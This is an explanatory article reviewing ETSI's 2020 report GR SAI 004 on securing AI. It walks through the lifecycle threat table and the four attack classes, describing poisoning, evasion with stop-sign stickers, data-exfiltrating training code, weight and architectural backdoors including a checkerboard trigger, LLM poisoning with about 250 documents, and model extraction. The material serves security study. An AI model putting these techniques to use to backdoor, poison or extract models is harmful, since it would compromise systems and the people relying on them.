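# ETSI GR SAI 004: The 2020 Problem Statement on Securing Artificial Intelligence

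## What the report is and what ETSI wanted from it

*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (GR SAI 004) is a 24-page report published in 2020 by the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). It describes how attackers can interfere with AI systems, mainly those that use machine learning. It was the first publication of an industry group that ETSI had set up a year earlier to work on AI security. The group examined each stage of building a machine learning system, from collecting the data to updating the finished model, noted what could go wrong at each stage, and described four classes of attack. Shorter passages cover bias, ethics, explainability and misuses of AI, such as imitating a person's voice. In January 2025 ETSI replaced the report with TR 104 221, which keeps most of the text.

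GR SAI 004 contains no rules. ETSI publishes several kinds of document, and this kind has very little formal weight.

### ETSI and its documents

ETSI is best known for helping to develop mobile phone standards, from GSM to 5G. It is a non-profit association under French law, with headquarters at Sophia Antipolis, near Nice, according to the statutes in force while the report was being written (ETSI, 2020). Its members include manufacturers, network operators, government bodies, universities and consultancies. The European Union recognises ETSI, CEN and Cenelec as the three organisations that adopt European standards.

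Many ETSI publications are not European Standards. The main types in ETSI's *Standards, Specifications and Reports* differ in what they may contain and who has to approve them.

| Document | What it contains | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| European Standard (EN) | Material for needs specific to Europe, or an answer to a request from the European Commission | National standards bodies |
| ETSI Standard (ES) | Technical requirements | ETSI's whole membership |
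| Technical Specification (TS) | Technical requirements that users need quickly | The technical committee that drafted it |
| Technical Report (TR) | Explanatory material | The technical committee that drafted it |
| Group Specification (GS) | Requirements, explanatory material or both | An Industry Specification Group |
| Group Report (GR) | Informative material only | An Industry Specification Group |

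The approval processes for the top and bottom rows differ considerably. A European Standard goes through a public enquiry and needs at least 71% of the weighted national votes, according to the standards-making guide on the same page as ETSI's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (CVD)* policy. An Industry Specification Group, which ETSI's members can set up quickly for a single area of technology, approves its own reports and sends them to the secretariat for publication.

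A Group Report is not binding, and neither is a standard by itself. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), a standard is a technical specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". A law, a regulator or a company's own policy can make a standard mandatory, but only if the standard contains requirements to comply with. GR SAI 004 contains no requirements; ETSI's drafters reserve the verb "shall" for them, and the notice on wording at the front of the report does not list it. According to a disclaimer on the cover, the report represents the views of the members who took part in the group, and not necessarily those of ETSI's whole membership.

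### The group and its three aims

ETSI (2019) announced the Industry Specification Group on Securing Artificial Intelligence (ISG SAI) at the start of October 2019. The founding members included the telecoms operators BT and Telefónica, the equipment maker Huawei, the consultancy Cadzow Communications and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). They first met on 23 October. ETSI (2020) reported in January that the group had appointed Alex Leadbeater of BT as chair at its second meeting, with Kate Reed of the NCSC and Tieyan Li of Huawei as vice chairs. None of the founders that ETSI named was primarily an AI company, and they brought the habits of network security to the group.

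ETSI gave the group three aims. The first was to secure AI from attack, for example where an AI component is part of a larger system that needs defending. The second was to counter AI that attackers use to strengthen more conventional attacks, and the third was to use AI for defence, as in malware detection. ETSI set these aims because it thought network engineers' established cycle of identifying risks, protecting against them, detecting intrusions and responding needed another look once an autonomous machine was making decisions. Such a machine might act against the people relying on it, by design or through somebody's malice. The 2020 report mostly addresses the first aim, though its examples of forged voices and handwriting belong to the second.

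ETSI made strong claims about the novelty of the work. ETSI (2021) announced the report under a headline about paving the way for the "First World Standards in Securing Artificial Intelligence", and quoted Leadbeater as saying that there was a lot of discussion about AI ethics but "none" about standards for securing AI. ETSI also called the group the first standardisation initiative dedicated to securing AI, and ITWeb's *First global standards for securing AI on the way* (2021) repeated the claim. This may well be true if it refers only to standing groups devoted to the subject. But Leadbeater's "none" is an overstatement, because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had already drafted a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST IR 8269. The ETSI group knew of this draft, since it is the only entry in the report's bibliography.

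### The model: a problem statement for virtual networks

In standards work, a problem statement comes before any requirements. The people involved use it to agree on what is wrong and which part of it is theirs to fix. ETSI modelled this one on its own *Network Functions Virtualisation (NFV); NFV Security; Problem Statement* (2014), or GS NFV-SEC 001. Bob Briscoe of BT led the drafting of the 2014 document, and staff from Huawei and Telefónica contributed, so three of the companies that founded the AI group had already helped write a problem statement.

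It addressed a change in how operators build networks. Firewalls, routers and similar equipment used to come as separate boxes. With network functions virtualisation, they become programs on ordinary servers, where a layer of software called the hypervisor lets several virtual machines share the same hardware. Briscoe and the other contributors set aside the threats that any virtualised system faces, such as memory leaking between virtual machines, and the threats that any network faces, such as floods of traffic. They kept only the threats that arose from combining the two, which left ten areas of concern, and acknowledged that the hypervisor could also remove some old threats.

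One of the ten problems is how to show that a virtual network is connected only as intended. An attacker who wanted to join two physical networks that should stay apart had to enter a building and plug something in, but someone with access to a virtual network's software can do it remotely. An operator therefore has to be able to show that every path between a customer's network and the core runs through a firewall, and that nobody can add a path that avoids it. The contributors believed that no product or standard did this for a whole system, and called it a possible gap in standards coverage. On another problem, the test interfaces that developers leave in their products, they advised the other NFV working groups to discourage fixed, built-in passwords and ideally to disable such interfaces permanently before a function goes into service. On secure clocks, they advised adopting whatever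 the cloud industry settled on, and taking the matter to a standards organisation if it settled on nothing.

ETSI later called the document "highly influential" in guiding the scope of its work on virtual networks. Every work item that the NFV security group went on to accept addressed a problem from the 2014 list, except for a study of OpenStack, an open-source cloud platform.

### What ETSI promised and what it published

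When ETSI launched its Securing AI group in 2019, it said the problem statement would "define and prioritize potential AI threats along with recommended actions", and that these recommendations would then determine the scope and timescales of the group's further work.

The December 2020 text defines threats but does not rank them. The group calls training the most critical stage of the lifecycle and remarks that many attacks have stayed theoretical because attackers lack a motive or a reward, but neither observation would help a reader decide which attack to defend against first. The text includes some advice, such as checking that the labels on training data are accurate and managing updates to a model's parameters carefully, but no clause collects it into recommendations, and hardly any of it concerns what the group should do next. The 2014 document did not rank its ten areas either, but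 its practice was to end a problem with a note on who should take it up, which GR SAI 004 mostly does not do.

The published recommendations came too late to set the group's agenda. By January 2020, eleven months before publication, ETSI was already listing the other reports the group would write, on threat terminology, the data supply chain, mitigation and security testing. Drafts of the problem statement may have influenced that list.

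The group makes its clearest statement about standards in one sentence of the clause on testing (4.3.7.2), where it writes that standardisation of "adversarial testing and formal verification algorithms will be important" for making trained models robust.

Adversarial testing is a search for inputs that make a model fail. In ordinary testing, developers hold back part of their data and count the model's mistakes on it, which gives a fair estimate of its average performance but can easily miss a rare disaster. Suppose a driving system fails in one situation out of 100,000. A test on 1,000 randomly chosen situations has about a 1% chance of finding that failure. An adversarial tester instead uses the results so far, or the model's internals, to look for situations where failure is more likely.

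Formal verification tries to prove that a model's answer will stay the same when its input changes within set limits. Suppose a model correctly reads a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit as a 7, and every pixel could become one shade lighter or darker. Each of the 784 pixels then has up to three possible values, which makes as many as 3^784 images, or roughly 10^374, far too many to test. The group mentions putting bounds on the output instead. A verification program starts from the permitted range of each pixel and calculates, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain every value the network could produce. Let L(7) be the bottom of the calculated range for the score of "7", and U(j) the top of the range for another digit j. If L(7) > U(j) for every other digit, no image in the set can change the answer. If the inequality fails, the result is inconclusive, because the calculated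 ranges may be wider than the real ones.

Testing can find failures but can't rule them out, and verification can rule them out only for the changes that someone thought to specify. Standards would help because a supplier's assurance that it has tested a model adversarially means little to a buyer who doesn't know how long the search ran or which changes to the input it allowed. The report doesn't discuss this, or say which methods or limits a standard should fix.

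### The basic terms

The group defined AI first. It considered the Association for Computing Machinery's classification, which splits the field into eleven categories, but found it too complex for a concise definition. It instead defined AI as a system's ability to use procedures and representations, whether explicit or implicit, to do things that people would call intelligent in a human. A chess program with written rules for judging a position uses explicit representations, while a neural network trained to recognise faces has implicit ones, spread over its numerical weights.

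This definition of AI is so wide that it arguably covers a pocket calculator, since people regard long division as a sign of intelligence in a child. Very little in the rest of the report depends on it, because the group immediately narrows its attention to machine learning, where a system gets its behaviour from data or experience. The report distinguishes supervised learning (all the training data has labels), semi-supervised learning (some of it does), unsupervised learning (the model looks for structure in data without labels) and reinforcement learning (an agent acts in an environment and learns to increase its reward).

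The group defines "secure" in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability, three properties long familiar from the security of other computer systems. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can get at information. For example, a stranger who queries a diagnostic model should not be able to recover the patient records it was trained on. Integrity means that information and the methods that process it are accurate and complete. Relabelling stop signs as speed limits in a set of training images damages the integrity of the data. Availability means that an authorised user can reach and use a system on demand. A bank's fraud detector loses availability if it stops answering while payments are coming in.

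Finally, the group classifies attacks by what the attacker knows. In a full knowledge attack, the attacker knows the system's inputs, outputs, and internal design and operation, like an engineer who leaves a company with a copy of the model. In a partial knowledge attack, the attacker has only a limited understanding of the system's internals. For example, a competitor might know from a published article what type of network a company uses, but not its weights. In a zero knowledge attack, the attacker knows only the inputs and outputs, like a customer who sends photographs to a paid recognition service and gets labels back. Other writers call these white-box, grey-box and black-box attacks.

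The scale grades only what an attacker knows, and one of the group's own examples shows why this is a limitation. An attacker who knows neither the original training data nor the model's parameters adds synthetic examples to the training set, with labels made to carry information about the original data. The trained model then leaks that information in response to the malicious inputs. The group correctly classifies this as zero knowledge under its own definition, but the attacker can add to the training set, which an ordinary customer cannot do. Anyone who uses the grades to judge a threat therefore has to consider separately which parts of the system the attacker can reach.

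## What the report counts as a security problem of AI

ETSI's group asked what could damage confidentiality, integrity or availability at each of the eight stages in a machine learning system's life, and summarised its findings in a table. It left out challenges that are "generic across all hardware and software systems". A stolen administrator password, for example, doesn't count, even if the server it unlocks runs a classifier.

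| Clause | Stage | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3.2 | Data acquisition | – | Yes | – |
| 4.3.3 | Data curation | – | Yes | – |
| 4.3.4 | Model design | Generic issues only | Generic issues only | Generic issues only |
| 4.3.5 | Software build | Generic issues only | Generic issues only | Generic issues only |
| 4.3.6 | Training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4.3.7 | Testing | – | – | Yes |
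| 4.3.8 | Deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4.3.9 | Upgrades | – | Yes | Yes |

### A traffic-sign classifier, stage by stage

Suppose a carmaker wants a classifier that reads traffic signs from a camera. It first acquires photographs from its own test cars and from public collections. Anyone who contributes to a public collection can plant misleading pictures in it, which is a form of poisoning. The group also counts accidents as damage to integrity. For example, if nobody took photographs in winter, the classifier may fail on signs covered in snow. Thieves could also copy the photographs, but the table has no confidentiality entry for this stage, presumably because any stored file carries that risk.

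During curation, the carmaker's staff clean and label the photographs. A dishonest labeller could swap labels on purpose, but ordinary processing can also corrupt the data. For example, programmers often enlarge a set of images by adding mirrored copies. A mirrored "turn left" sign shows "turn right", but the copy would keep the "turn left" label.

In the design stage, engineers choose the layers of the network and the function that measures its errors. In the build stage, they write the software, using existing tools and libraries. The group found only generic problems in both stages.

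All three kinds of problem can arise in training. The finished model may retain some of the photographs, including the faces of passers-by (confidentiality). An attacker may plant a backdoor that makes the classifier misread any sign with a certain sticker, or may alter the learning algorithm so that the classifier gets chosen signs wrong while still scoring well on the carmaker's tests (integrity). Heavier poisoning could make the classifier too inaccurate to use (availability).

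The entry for testing is harder to understand. If the test photographs include no signs at dusk, the carmaker won't notice that the classifier fails at dusk. The group calls this an availability problem because a function that does not meet its specification is not available to the user. This stretches the group's own definition of availability, which is being able to reach and use a system on demand. It also makes a misread stop sign an availability problem at the testing stage and an integrity problem once the car is on the road.

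After deployment, an attacker can damage the system's integrity by altering a road sign or by showing the car's camera the sticker that triggers the backdoor. Someone who can query the model may learn about the photographs used to train it, and someone who owns the car can remove its computer and try to copy the model. Other inputs may make the system fail completely. When the carmaker sends out new parameters, the update can activate a backdoor left over from training, or the parameters themselves may be poisoned.

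### How a model can carry off its training data

Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017), in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, devised the attacks behind the report's confidentiality entry for training. Their attacker supplies training code to a company that has private data. The company runs the code on a secure computer with no outside connection, checks that the resulting model is accurate, and publishes the model or lets customers query it. The attacker has no direct access to the data, but the code can hide some of it inside the model.

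In one method, the malicious code trains a normal model and then overwrites the least significant bits of its parameters with compressed training data. Each parameter in the experiments was a 32-bit number, and the last bits hardly affected the model's answers. Song and colleagues overwrote 22 bits of each parameter in a text classifier with 2.6 million parameters. That gave them about 57 million bits, enough for 70% of the training documents, and accuracy barely changed, from 80.58% to 80.60%. ETSI's group calls the overwritten bits "unused bits" and says that the attacker needs some knowledge of the parameters. In the original attack, the attacker needs a copy of the whole model to read the bits.

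The other method works even if the attacker can only send inputs and see the predicted labels. The code adds synthetic images to the training set, with labels that encode the secret. Song and colleagues tried this on a classifier that labels faces as male or female, so each synthetic image could carry one bit. Storing a grey 50-by-50-pixel face at 4 bits per pixel took 2,500 × 4 = 10,000 synthetic images, and they hid 17 faces using 170,000. The attacker can generate the same images again, submit them to the finished model and reconstruct the faces from the predicted labels. The recovered faces were recognisable, and the classifier's accuracy fell by only half a percentage point, to 96.94%.

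The ETSI group took its "zero knowledge" example from this attack but left out that the attacker's code reads the training data and writes the revealing labels. The attack depends on this access, because nobody could write such labels without seeing the data.

Neural networks can also memorise training data and leak it when nobody has tampered with them, according to *The Secret Sharer* (2018). The ETSI group recognised that data integrity can be damaged by accident during collection, but both of its examples of leaks at the training stage require an attacker.

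### Transfer learning and "denial of features"

In transfer learning, a developer takes a model trained for one task and adjusts it for another, usually with much less data. The carmaker might download a classifier for German signs and adapt it to Belgian ones. The group worries most that the new model will inherit a backdoor from the old one. It also notes that an attacker can retune a network for malicious purposes with only a few examples, and that meta-learning, which prepares a model to adapt quickly, arguably makes this easier. Someone can also use the features a network has learned to infer things its developer never intended. For example, a network that recognises faces might help someone guess people's ages.

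In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) tested whether a backdoor survives when a model is adapted to new data. They put backdoors into models for German traffic signs, using 19,829 images, and then adapted the models to 3,158 images of Belgian signs. A backdoor written directly into the weights vanished after one pass through the Belgian images, while one from poisoned data faded slowly. Adapting a model therefore gives some protection, but the backdoor may remain if the developer stops early.

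"Denial of features", the most obscure item in the group's list, concerns clustering, where a program sorts unlabelled records into groups. Some features of a record are more useful for this than others. *Feature Selection in Mixture-Based Clustering* (Law, Jain and Figueiredo, 2002) estimates how useful each feature is (its "saliency") instead of simply keeping or dropping it. *Component-based feature saliency for clustering* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2019) measures saliency separately for each component of the clustering model and applies this method to network traffic to detect intrusions.

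Suppose a program groups network connections by the amount of data sent, with a weight of 0.9, and by the hour of day, with a weight of 0.1. A connection used to steal files differs from normal traffic by one unit in the amount of data and not at all in the hour, so the weighted difference is 0.9. If an attacker gets the program to swap the weights, the difference falls to 0.1 and the theft looks much more like normal traffic.

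The group cites no source for this attack and does not explain how changing the values of features would reverse the weights. The term seems to be rare outside ETSI. Perhaps the attacker sends many connections with random amounts of data, until the amount no longer separates one group from another. An attacker who targets clustering also has to find a real record that produces the desired feature values, a practical obstacle that *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (2018) calls the inverse feature-mapping problem.

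"Availability" has a loose meaning in this example, because the program keeps running but gives wrong answers. "Integrity" might seem the better label, but researchers on clustering also use "availability" this way. *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering* (2020) describes earlier poisoning attacks as violating availability because they make the clusters worse.

### Are design and build really generic?

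Later research suggests that the group's conclusion about model design was wrong. Bober-Irizar and colleagues built a backdoor into a network's architecture, meaning its layers and the connections between them. They added a connection that carries the original image directly to a late layer, where a fixed formula detects a tiny black-and-white checkerboard.

The formula takes pixel values x between −1 (black) and 1 (white). With the settings the researchers give for a simpler version of the detector, the whiteness score (e^x − 1)^10 is about 224 for a white pixel, 0 for a mid-grey one and 0.01 for a black one. Replacing x with −x gives the blackness score. The detector averages each score over a patch of 3 by 3 pixels and multiplies the two averages. An all-white patch gets about 224 × 0.01, or roughly 2. A checkerboard with five white and four black pixels gets about 125 × 100, or roughly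 12,400, which is large enough to overwhelm the rest of the network.

Training doesn't change the formula, so the backdoor survives even if the user discards the attacker's weights and retrains from scratch on different data. Bober-Irizar and colleagues tested this with photographs of twelve celebrities. After retraining, the model identified every face as Will Smith when the checkerboard was in the corner of the photograph, while backdoors stored in the weights had disappeared.

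In this form of the attack, the attacker can't choose which wrong answer the model gives. A careful engineer can also spot the unusual connection, though this is harder in networks that a program has designed automatically. The attack is still specific to machine learning by the group's own test, because its code contains only the kind of arithmetic found in any neural network and does harm only by changing what the model predicts. This holds even though slipping bad code into a public repository is an old trick, as a defender of the group's verdict might point out. The group could not have known of this paper in 2020, but ETSI repeated the verdict word for word in January 2025. Later that year, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, still described the threat as "under-examined".

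Malicious model files are a better fit for "generic". Many developers save models in pickle, a Python format whose files can contain instructions that run when someone opens them. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) reports numerous malicious repositories on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, and says attackers used the pickle files in them for phishing. The same attack works on any Python program that opens pickle files from strangers, even if the model never makes a prediction. One proposed remedy, *PickleBall* (2025), loads the files more safely and doesn't change how models learn. Machine learning has made the problem more common, because developers routinely download large files from people they don't know.

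Song and colleagues' attack is a more awkward problem for the verdict that software build has "generic issues only", because the ETSI group cited the attack in 2020. The attacker supplies code, which is part of the build stage as the group describes it. Ordinary precautions such as cutting the computer off from the internet don't help, since the stolen data leaves inside the model. The group filed the attack under training, where the damage happens. This is defensible, but an engineer responsible for the build who relied on the verdict would have no reason to check what the data augmentation code does.

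### Bias, ethics and other borderline matters

The group discusses several problems that it mostly doesn't regard as security problems. Bias comes closest to being one. It may come from choosing data that confirms an assumption, from an unrepresentative sample, from a few extreme values, or from a model that is too simple or too complex. The group distinguishes bias from deliberate tendencies, such as a self-driving car that errs on the side of caution. It concludes that bias is not necessarily a security issue, because it may only mean that a system fails to meet its functional requirement. But in the clause on testing, the group calls failure to meet the specification an availability problem, even when the failure occurs naturally.

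The report's main example of bias also looks very much like an attack. In 2016 a company launched a chatbot on social networks, and within hours internet trolls had manipulated it into posting highly offensive messages. ETSI added in 2025 that such cases are hard to isolate as cybersecurity issues and belong to wider societal security.

Ethics takes up about twice as much space in the report as the four classes of attack. The group covers the use of personal data, a fatal accident with a self-driving car in Arizona in 2018, and medical systems whose performance varied widely. One system outperformed five of six eye specialists, while another, in Korea, agreed with doctors only half the time. The group concludes that ethical concerns do not directly affect confidentiality, integrity or availability, but do affect whether people trust a system. This is mostly reasonable, but one of the group's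 examples is a home assistant that exposes business secrets, which is a loss of confidentiality.

The group considers explainability "more related to assurance and trust than to security". A doctor or a financial regulator may need to know why a system reached a decision, which is easy to determine for a decision tree but hard for a deep network. Explanation tools can also help to investigate attacks. Bober-Irizar and colleagues used SHAP, which estimates how much each pixel contributed to an answer, to compare backdoored models on images with and without the trigger. A defender could do the same only after finding an image that contains the trigger.

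The group accepts that specialised chips bring "an entirely different threat surface" but puts a full analysis of hardware out of scope. It mentions only one trade-off, that a trusted execution environment (a protected area of a processor) can shield a model but may run it too slowly.

The report has a short clause on misuse. A company may misuse data without meaning to, for example if its system evolves to produce new outputs and so uses personal data for something other than the agreed purpose. Someone may also use a working system to do harm, such as by generating speech to fool a voice-based login. Securing the speech generator would not prevent this, since it is working as designed.

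### The six "real world" cases

Only two of the six cases in the report's final clause are mainly attacks on AI, and several involve no observed attack. The group nevertheless introduces the clause as a description of "real-world attacks that have been observed on AI systems".

| Case | Type | What the group offers as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ad-blockers | Attack on AI | Advertisers disguising their web code, and a research demonstration |
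| Malware obfuscation | Attack on AI | A real practice, illustrated with a new detector |
| Deepfakes | Harmful use of AI | Hoaxes and financial fraud, without a source |
| Handwriting | Harmful use of AI | A research system that a forger could misuse |
| Human voice | Harmful use of AI | A research system that an impostor could misuse |
| Fake conversation | Possible harmful use of AI | A commercial chatbot |

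For ad-blockers, the group relied on *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018), which studied programs that recognise advertisements by their appearance. The researchers altered images very slightly so that the programs missed advertisements or blocked innocent content. In one demonstration, a user uploads a doctored picture to Facebook and the ad-blocker hides a different user's post. The group wrongly describes the targets as eight classifiers "currently available on the market". Two were networks that the researchers had built to emulate a commercial project, and another was a standard image-matching method. In the real-world case that *AdVersarial* reports, Facebook repeatedly scrambled the web code behind its "Sponsored" label so that ad-blockers could not find it, which defeats a text search and does not require fooling a trained model.

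Malware authors do disguise their programs to get past detectors, including those based on machine learning. But the paper the group cites, *DANdroid* (Millar, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2020), describes a defence against this, an Android malware detector that remained effective against four common methods of disguise.

The handwriting case is further from an attack. *My Text in Your Handwriting* (Haines, Mac Aodha and Brostow, 2016) describes a program that writes new text in a person's handwriting, well enough to convince casual observers. A criminal could use it for forgery, but in *New computer programme replicates handwriting* (2016) Brostow suggested that it could also help to detect forgeries. The voice case similarly combines a research paper on generating audio with a possible attack on voice-based logins. That attack would be both a harmful use of the speech generator and an attack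 on the system that checks voices. In the last case, a start-up released a chatbot that imitated characters from a television show. The group worries that people will behave less carefully if they can't tell a machine from a human, but describes no one who came to harm.

The 2016 chatbot would have been a better choice than most of these. It was a deployed AI system that hostile users had manipulated, but the group left it in the clause on bias.

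### How rare were real attacks?

In 2020 the group called practical attacks on AI "less common" than theoretical ones. By January 2025 ETSI had changed this to say practical attacks were increasingly being observed.

The malicious files on Hugging Face show that some attackers now have the motive that the group had found lacking. *ShadowPickle* (2026) cites press reports of more than 100 malicious models on the site in 2024, and of others in February 2025 that used a broken version of the pickle format to avoid detection. These attacks targeted people who download models, though, and the group would exclude them as generic problems. Deepfake fraud is real too, but it generally uses AI to deceive people. So the view that practical attacks are uncommon is out of date if it covers every attack involving AI. But these incidents are much weaker evidence about the attacks that take up most of the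 lifecycle table, where someone corrupts what a model learns or fools it with an altered input.

A short list of known cases may be incomplete. According to the group, poisoned data can be very hard to detect and small changes to an input may be impossible to detect, so some victims would never know they had been attacked. The group's point about motives also suggests where to look for attacks, such as in ad-blocking. Tramèr and colleagues note that publishers and advertising networks lose money to ad-blockers, and that they can study the blockers' code and prepare attacks in advance. About 30% of the 10,000 most popular websites were already changing their code to evade or detect ad-blockers.

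## The four classes of attack and how they are told apart

In clause 6 of the report, ETSI's group sorts attacks on AI into four classes: poisoning, evasion, backdoors and reverse engineering.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker compromises the model, "normally during the training phase", so that it behaves as the attacker wants after deployment. According to the group, the attacker can put wrong or wrongly labelled examples into the training data, interfere with the learning algorithm, or replace the finished model with a different one. In an evasion attack, which the group also calls an input attack, the attacker changes the model's input but not the model itself. In a backdoor attack, the attacker embeds a special pattern in the model during training and later uses a chosen input, the trigger, to set off an unexpected output. In reverse engineering, the attacker queries a hidden model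 and uses its answers to work out how it behaves or how its owner built it.

The group distinguishes the first three classes by when the attacker must act: only during training for poisoning, only while the system is in use for evasion, and at both stages for a backdoor attack. For the carmaker's traffic-sign classifier, mislabelling the training photographs is poisoning, and putting tape on a real stop sign is evasion. Training the classifier to misread any sign with a yellow sticker, and then putting such a sticker on a stop sign, is a backdoor attack.

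The tape and the yellow sticker may look much the same to someone at the junction, but they need different repairs. The tape exploits a weakness that arose in the classifier's ordinary training, so retraining on clean photographs may well leave it in place. The sticker works only because somebody planted the association, which retraining from scratch on clean photographs will usually remove.

Reverse engineering and evasion both happen while the system is in use, but they differ in the attacker's aim. The group's scheme therefore classifies attacks by both timing and aim.

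### Evasion

The group's main example of evasion is an experiment with road signs. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that a classifier would label it "Speed Limit 45". They photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. To rule out ordinary mistakes, they counted a success only if the classifier gave the stickered sign the wrong label they had chosen and labelled a clean sign correctly from the same position.

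The stickers succeeded from all 15 positions. A second design, which imitated graffiti lettering, succeeded from 10 of them. The researchers then drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour while filming it, and the first design fooled the classifier in 84.8% of the frames they sampled. Against another classifier, trained mostly on German signs, similar stickers succeeded from 80% of the positions and in 87.5% of the frames.

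These results are less alarming for real cars than they sound. Eykholt and colleagues had built both classifiers and knew everything about them. They also cropped each picture by hand, whereas a car's system has to locate a sign before classifying it. When they cropped the pictures partly at random, the rate at which the first classifier gave the chosen wrong answer fell to 70%, although it gave some wrong answer 90% of the time. The ETSI group cites the experiment in a passage about changes that are very hard or impossible to detect, which is misleading because the stickers were easy to see. The researchers had designed them to look like vandalism so that people would ignore them.

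Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe evasion outside the laboratory in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's current taxonomy of attacks (AI 100-2). In one case, analysts examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords) had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images rather than calculating tiny changes as researchers do. In another case, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts in the second half of 2020 to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Evasion was therefore already a practical problem when the ETSI group was writing, but mostly in cruder forms than in the research the group cited.

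Defences still lag behind attacks. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers broke 10 methods of detecting adversarial inputs in one study and 13 proposed defences in another. Adversarial training, which adds such inputs to the training set with their correct labels, has withstood attacks better, but it takes a lot of computation and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

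### Backdoors

For backdoors, the group cites *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017). The researchers wanted a face recognition system to identify anyone wearing a particular pair of reading glasses as a person of the attacker's choice, such as an employee with access to most of a building. The system would still recognise everyone else normally, including people wearing different glasses.

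Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the model or the existing training data and could only add a few examples. Many earlier studies of poisoning assumed the attacker controlled a large share of the data, such as 20%. Chen and colleagues needed about 50 examples in a training set of around 600,000, or less than 0.01%, for the trigger to work more than 90% of the time. When the trigger was a single image rather than a pattern anyone could wear, five examples were enough, a number that one dishonest member of a data collection team could add.

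*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes a much larger experiment by a team that included Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers added malicious documents to the training text of language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 documents were enough to compromise models of every size, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. According to Digital Watch's *Study warns that LLMs are vulnerable to minimal tampering*, the models produced gibberish whenever a planted phrase appeared. The Decoder reported in *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* that the documents made up as little as 0.00016% of the data.

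People had expected an attacker to need more poisoned documents as the training data grew. If an attacker needed a fixed share of the training text, and 250 documents were enough for the smallest model, the largest would take more than 5,000. Because the number stayed constant instead, a bigger training set gives no protection by itself. The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. But Anthropic described the backdoors as simple, with low-stakes effects. The experiment doesn't establish that 250 documents could plant a more complicated backdoor, such as a habit of writing insecure code, or that the number stays constant in models far larger than 13 billion parameters.

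The researchers called this poisoning, but under ETSI's test it is a backdoor, since someone has to plant the documents during training and someone has to enter the phrase later. The two labels are compatible because ETSI allows poisoning to be the first step of a backdoor attack. Two of the researchers, Davies and Gal (2025), also wrote of a "backdoor" vulnerability in a post with the same title.

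The case is much harder to classify if the planted phrase is a politician's name and the model gives a false summary whenever a user asks about that politician. The attacker doesn't have to come back, because ordinary users supply the trigger. Judged by when the attacker acts, this is poisoning, but the model has learned to respond to a trigger just as it did in the original experiment. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks in which users' own questions contain the trigger word, and call them targeted poisoning. The group defines a backdoor on the assumption that the attacker designs the later input, which fits a trigger such as a pair of glasses better than a common word that users type themselves.

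### Reverse engineering

The group cites a study of model extraction, *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). In it, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues asked whether a customer who pays for predictions from a company's secret model could build a copy of the model from those predictions alone.

Researchers trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and at BigML, a smaller prediction service, and then attacked them as an outsider would to make copies. Each copy matched its original on every input they tested.

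| Service | Type of model | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression (digits) | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression (census-style data) | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree (credit) | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree (survey) | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

BigML's lowest charge for 1,000 queries was between $0.10 and $5, depending on the subscription, so the more expensive of its two copies would have cost about $0.40 to $20. The attacks were this cheap partly because the services returned precise confidence scores with each label. If a service returned only labels, a copy could still match the original's output on more than 99% of inputs for several types of model, but making it could take up to 100 times as many queries.

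These were small models, and results for large ones are less dramatic. Vassilev and colleagues cite proofs that exact extraction is impossible in general, and that even building a functionally equivalent copy is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it efficiently in every case. Attackers can still recover parts of a large model. Researchers have worked out the internal width of commercial language models, and the contents of one layer, by querying them. Extraction can also help with other attacks. For example, someone with a good copy of a spam filter can practise evading it in private.

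Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The group describes extraction as reproducing the functionality of a machine learning system, which distillation at least partly does. Distillation also happens entirely while the original model is in use and requires no knowledge of its internals. It therefore falls under reverse engineering as the group defines it.

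Tramèr and colleagues wanted a copy that agreed with the original on almost every input, whereas a company that distils a commercial chatbot needs only a model that is good at the same tasks. It may even welcome disagreements that make its model more accurate. The company doesn't learn the original's parameters either. Developers also routinely distil their own models to make them smaller. The definition can't distinguish this from theft, because the two involve the same technical steps and differ in whether the owner permits them. Confidentiality, as the group defines it, does depend on authorisation, but a paying customer is authorised to see the answers. Whether the customer may train a competing model on them is a question about contracts and law.

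### Attacks that do not fit the phase test

The group's definition of poisoning conflicts with its test. The third kind of poisoning on its list, "model poisoning", means replacing the deployed model with another one, perhaps by changing a file on a server. An attacker does this after training, yet the group states in the clause on training that poisoning "requires action only in the training phase". The group also remarks that replacing a model resembles a traditional cyberattack. That is a good reason to leave it out, since the group had excluded problems common to all software.

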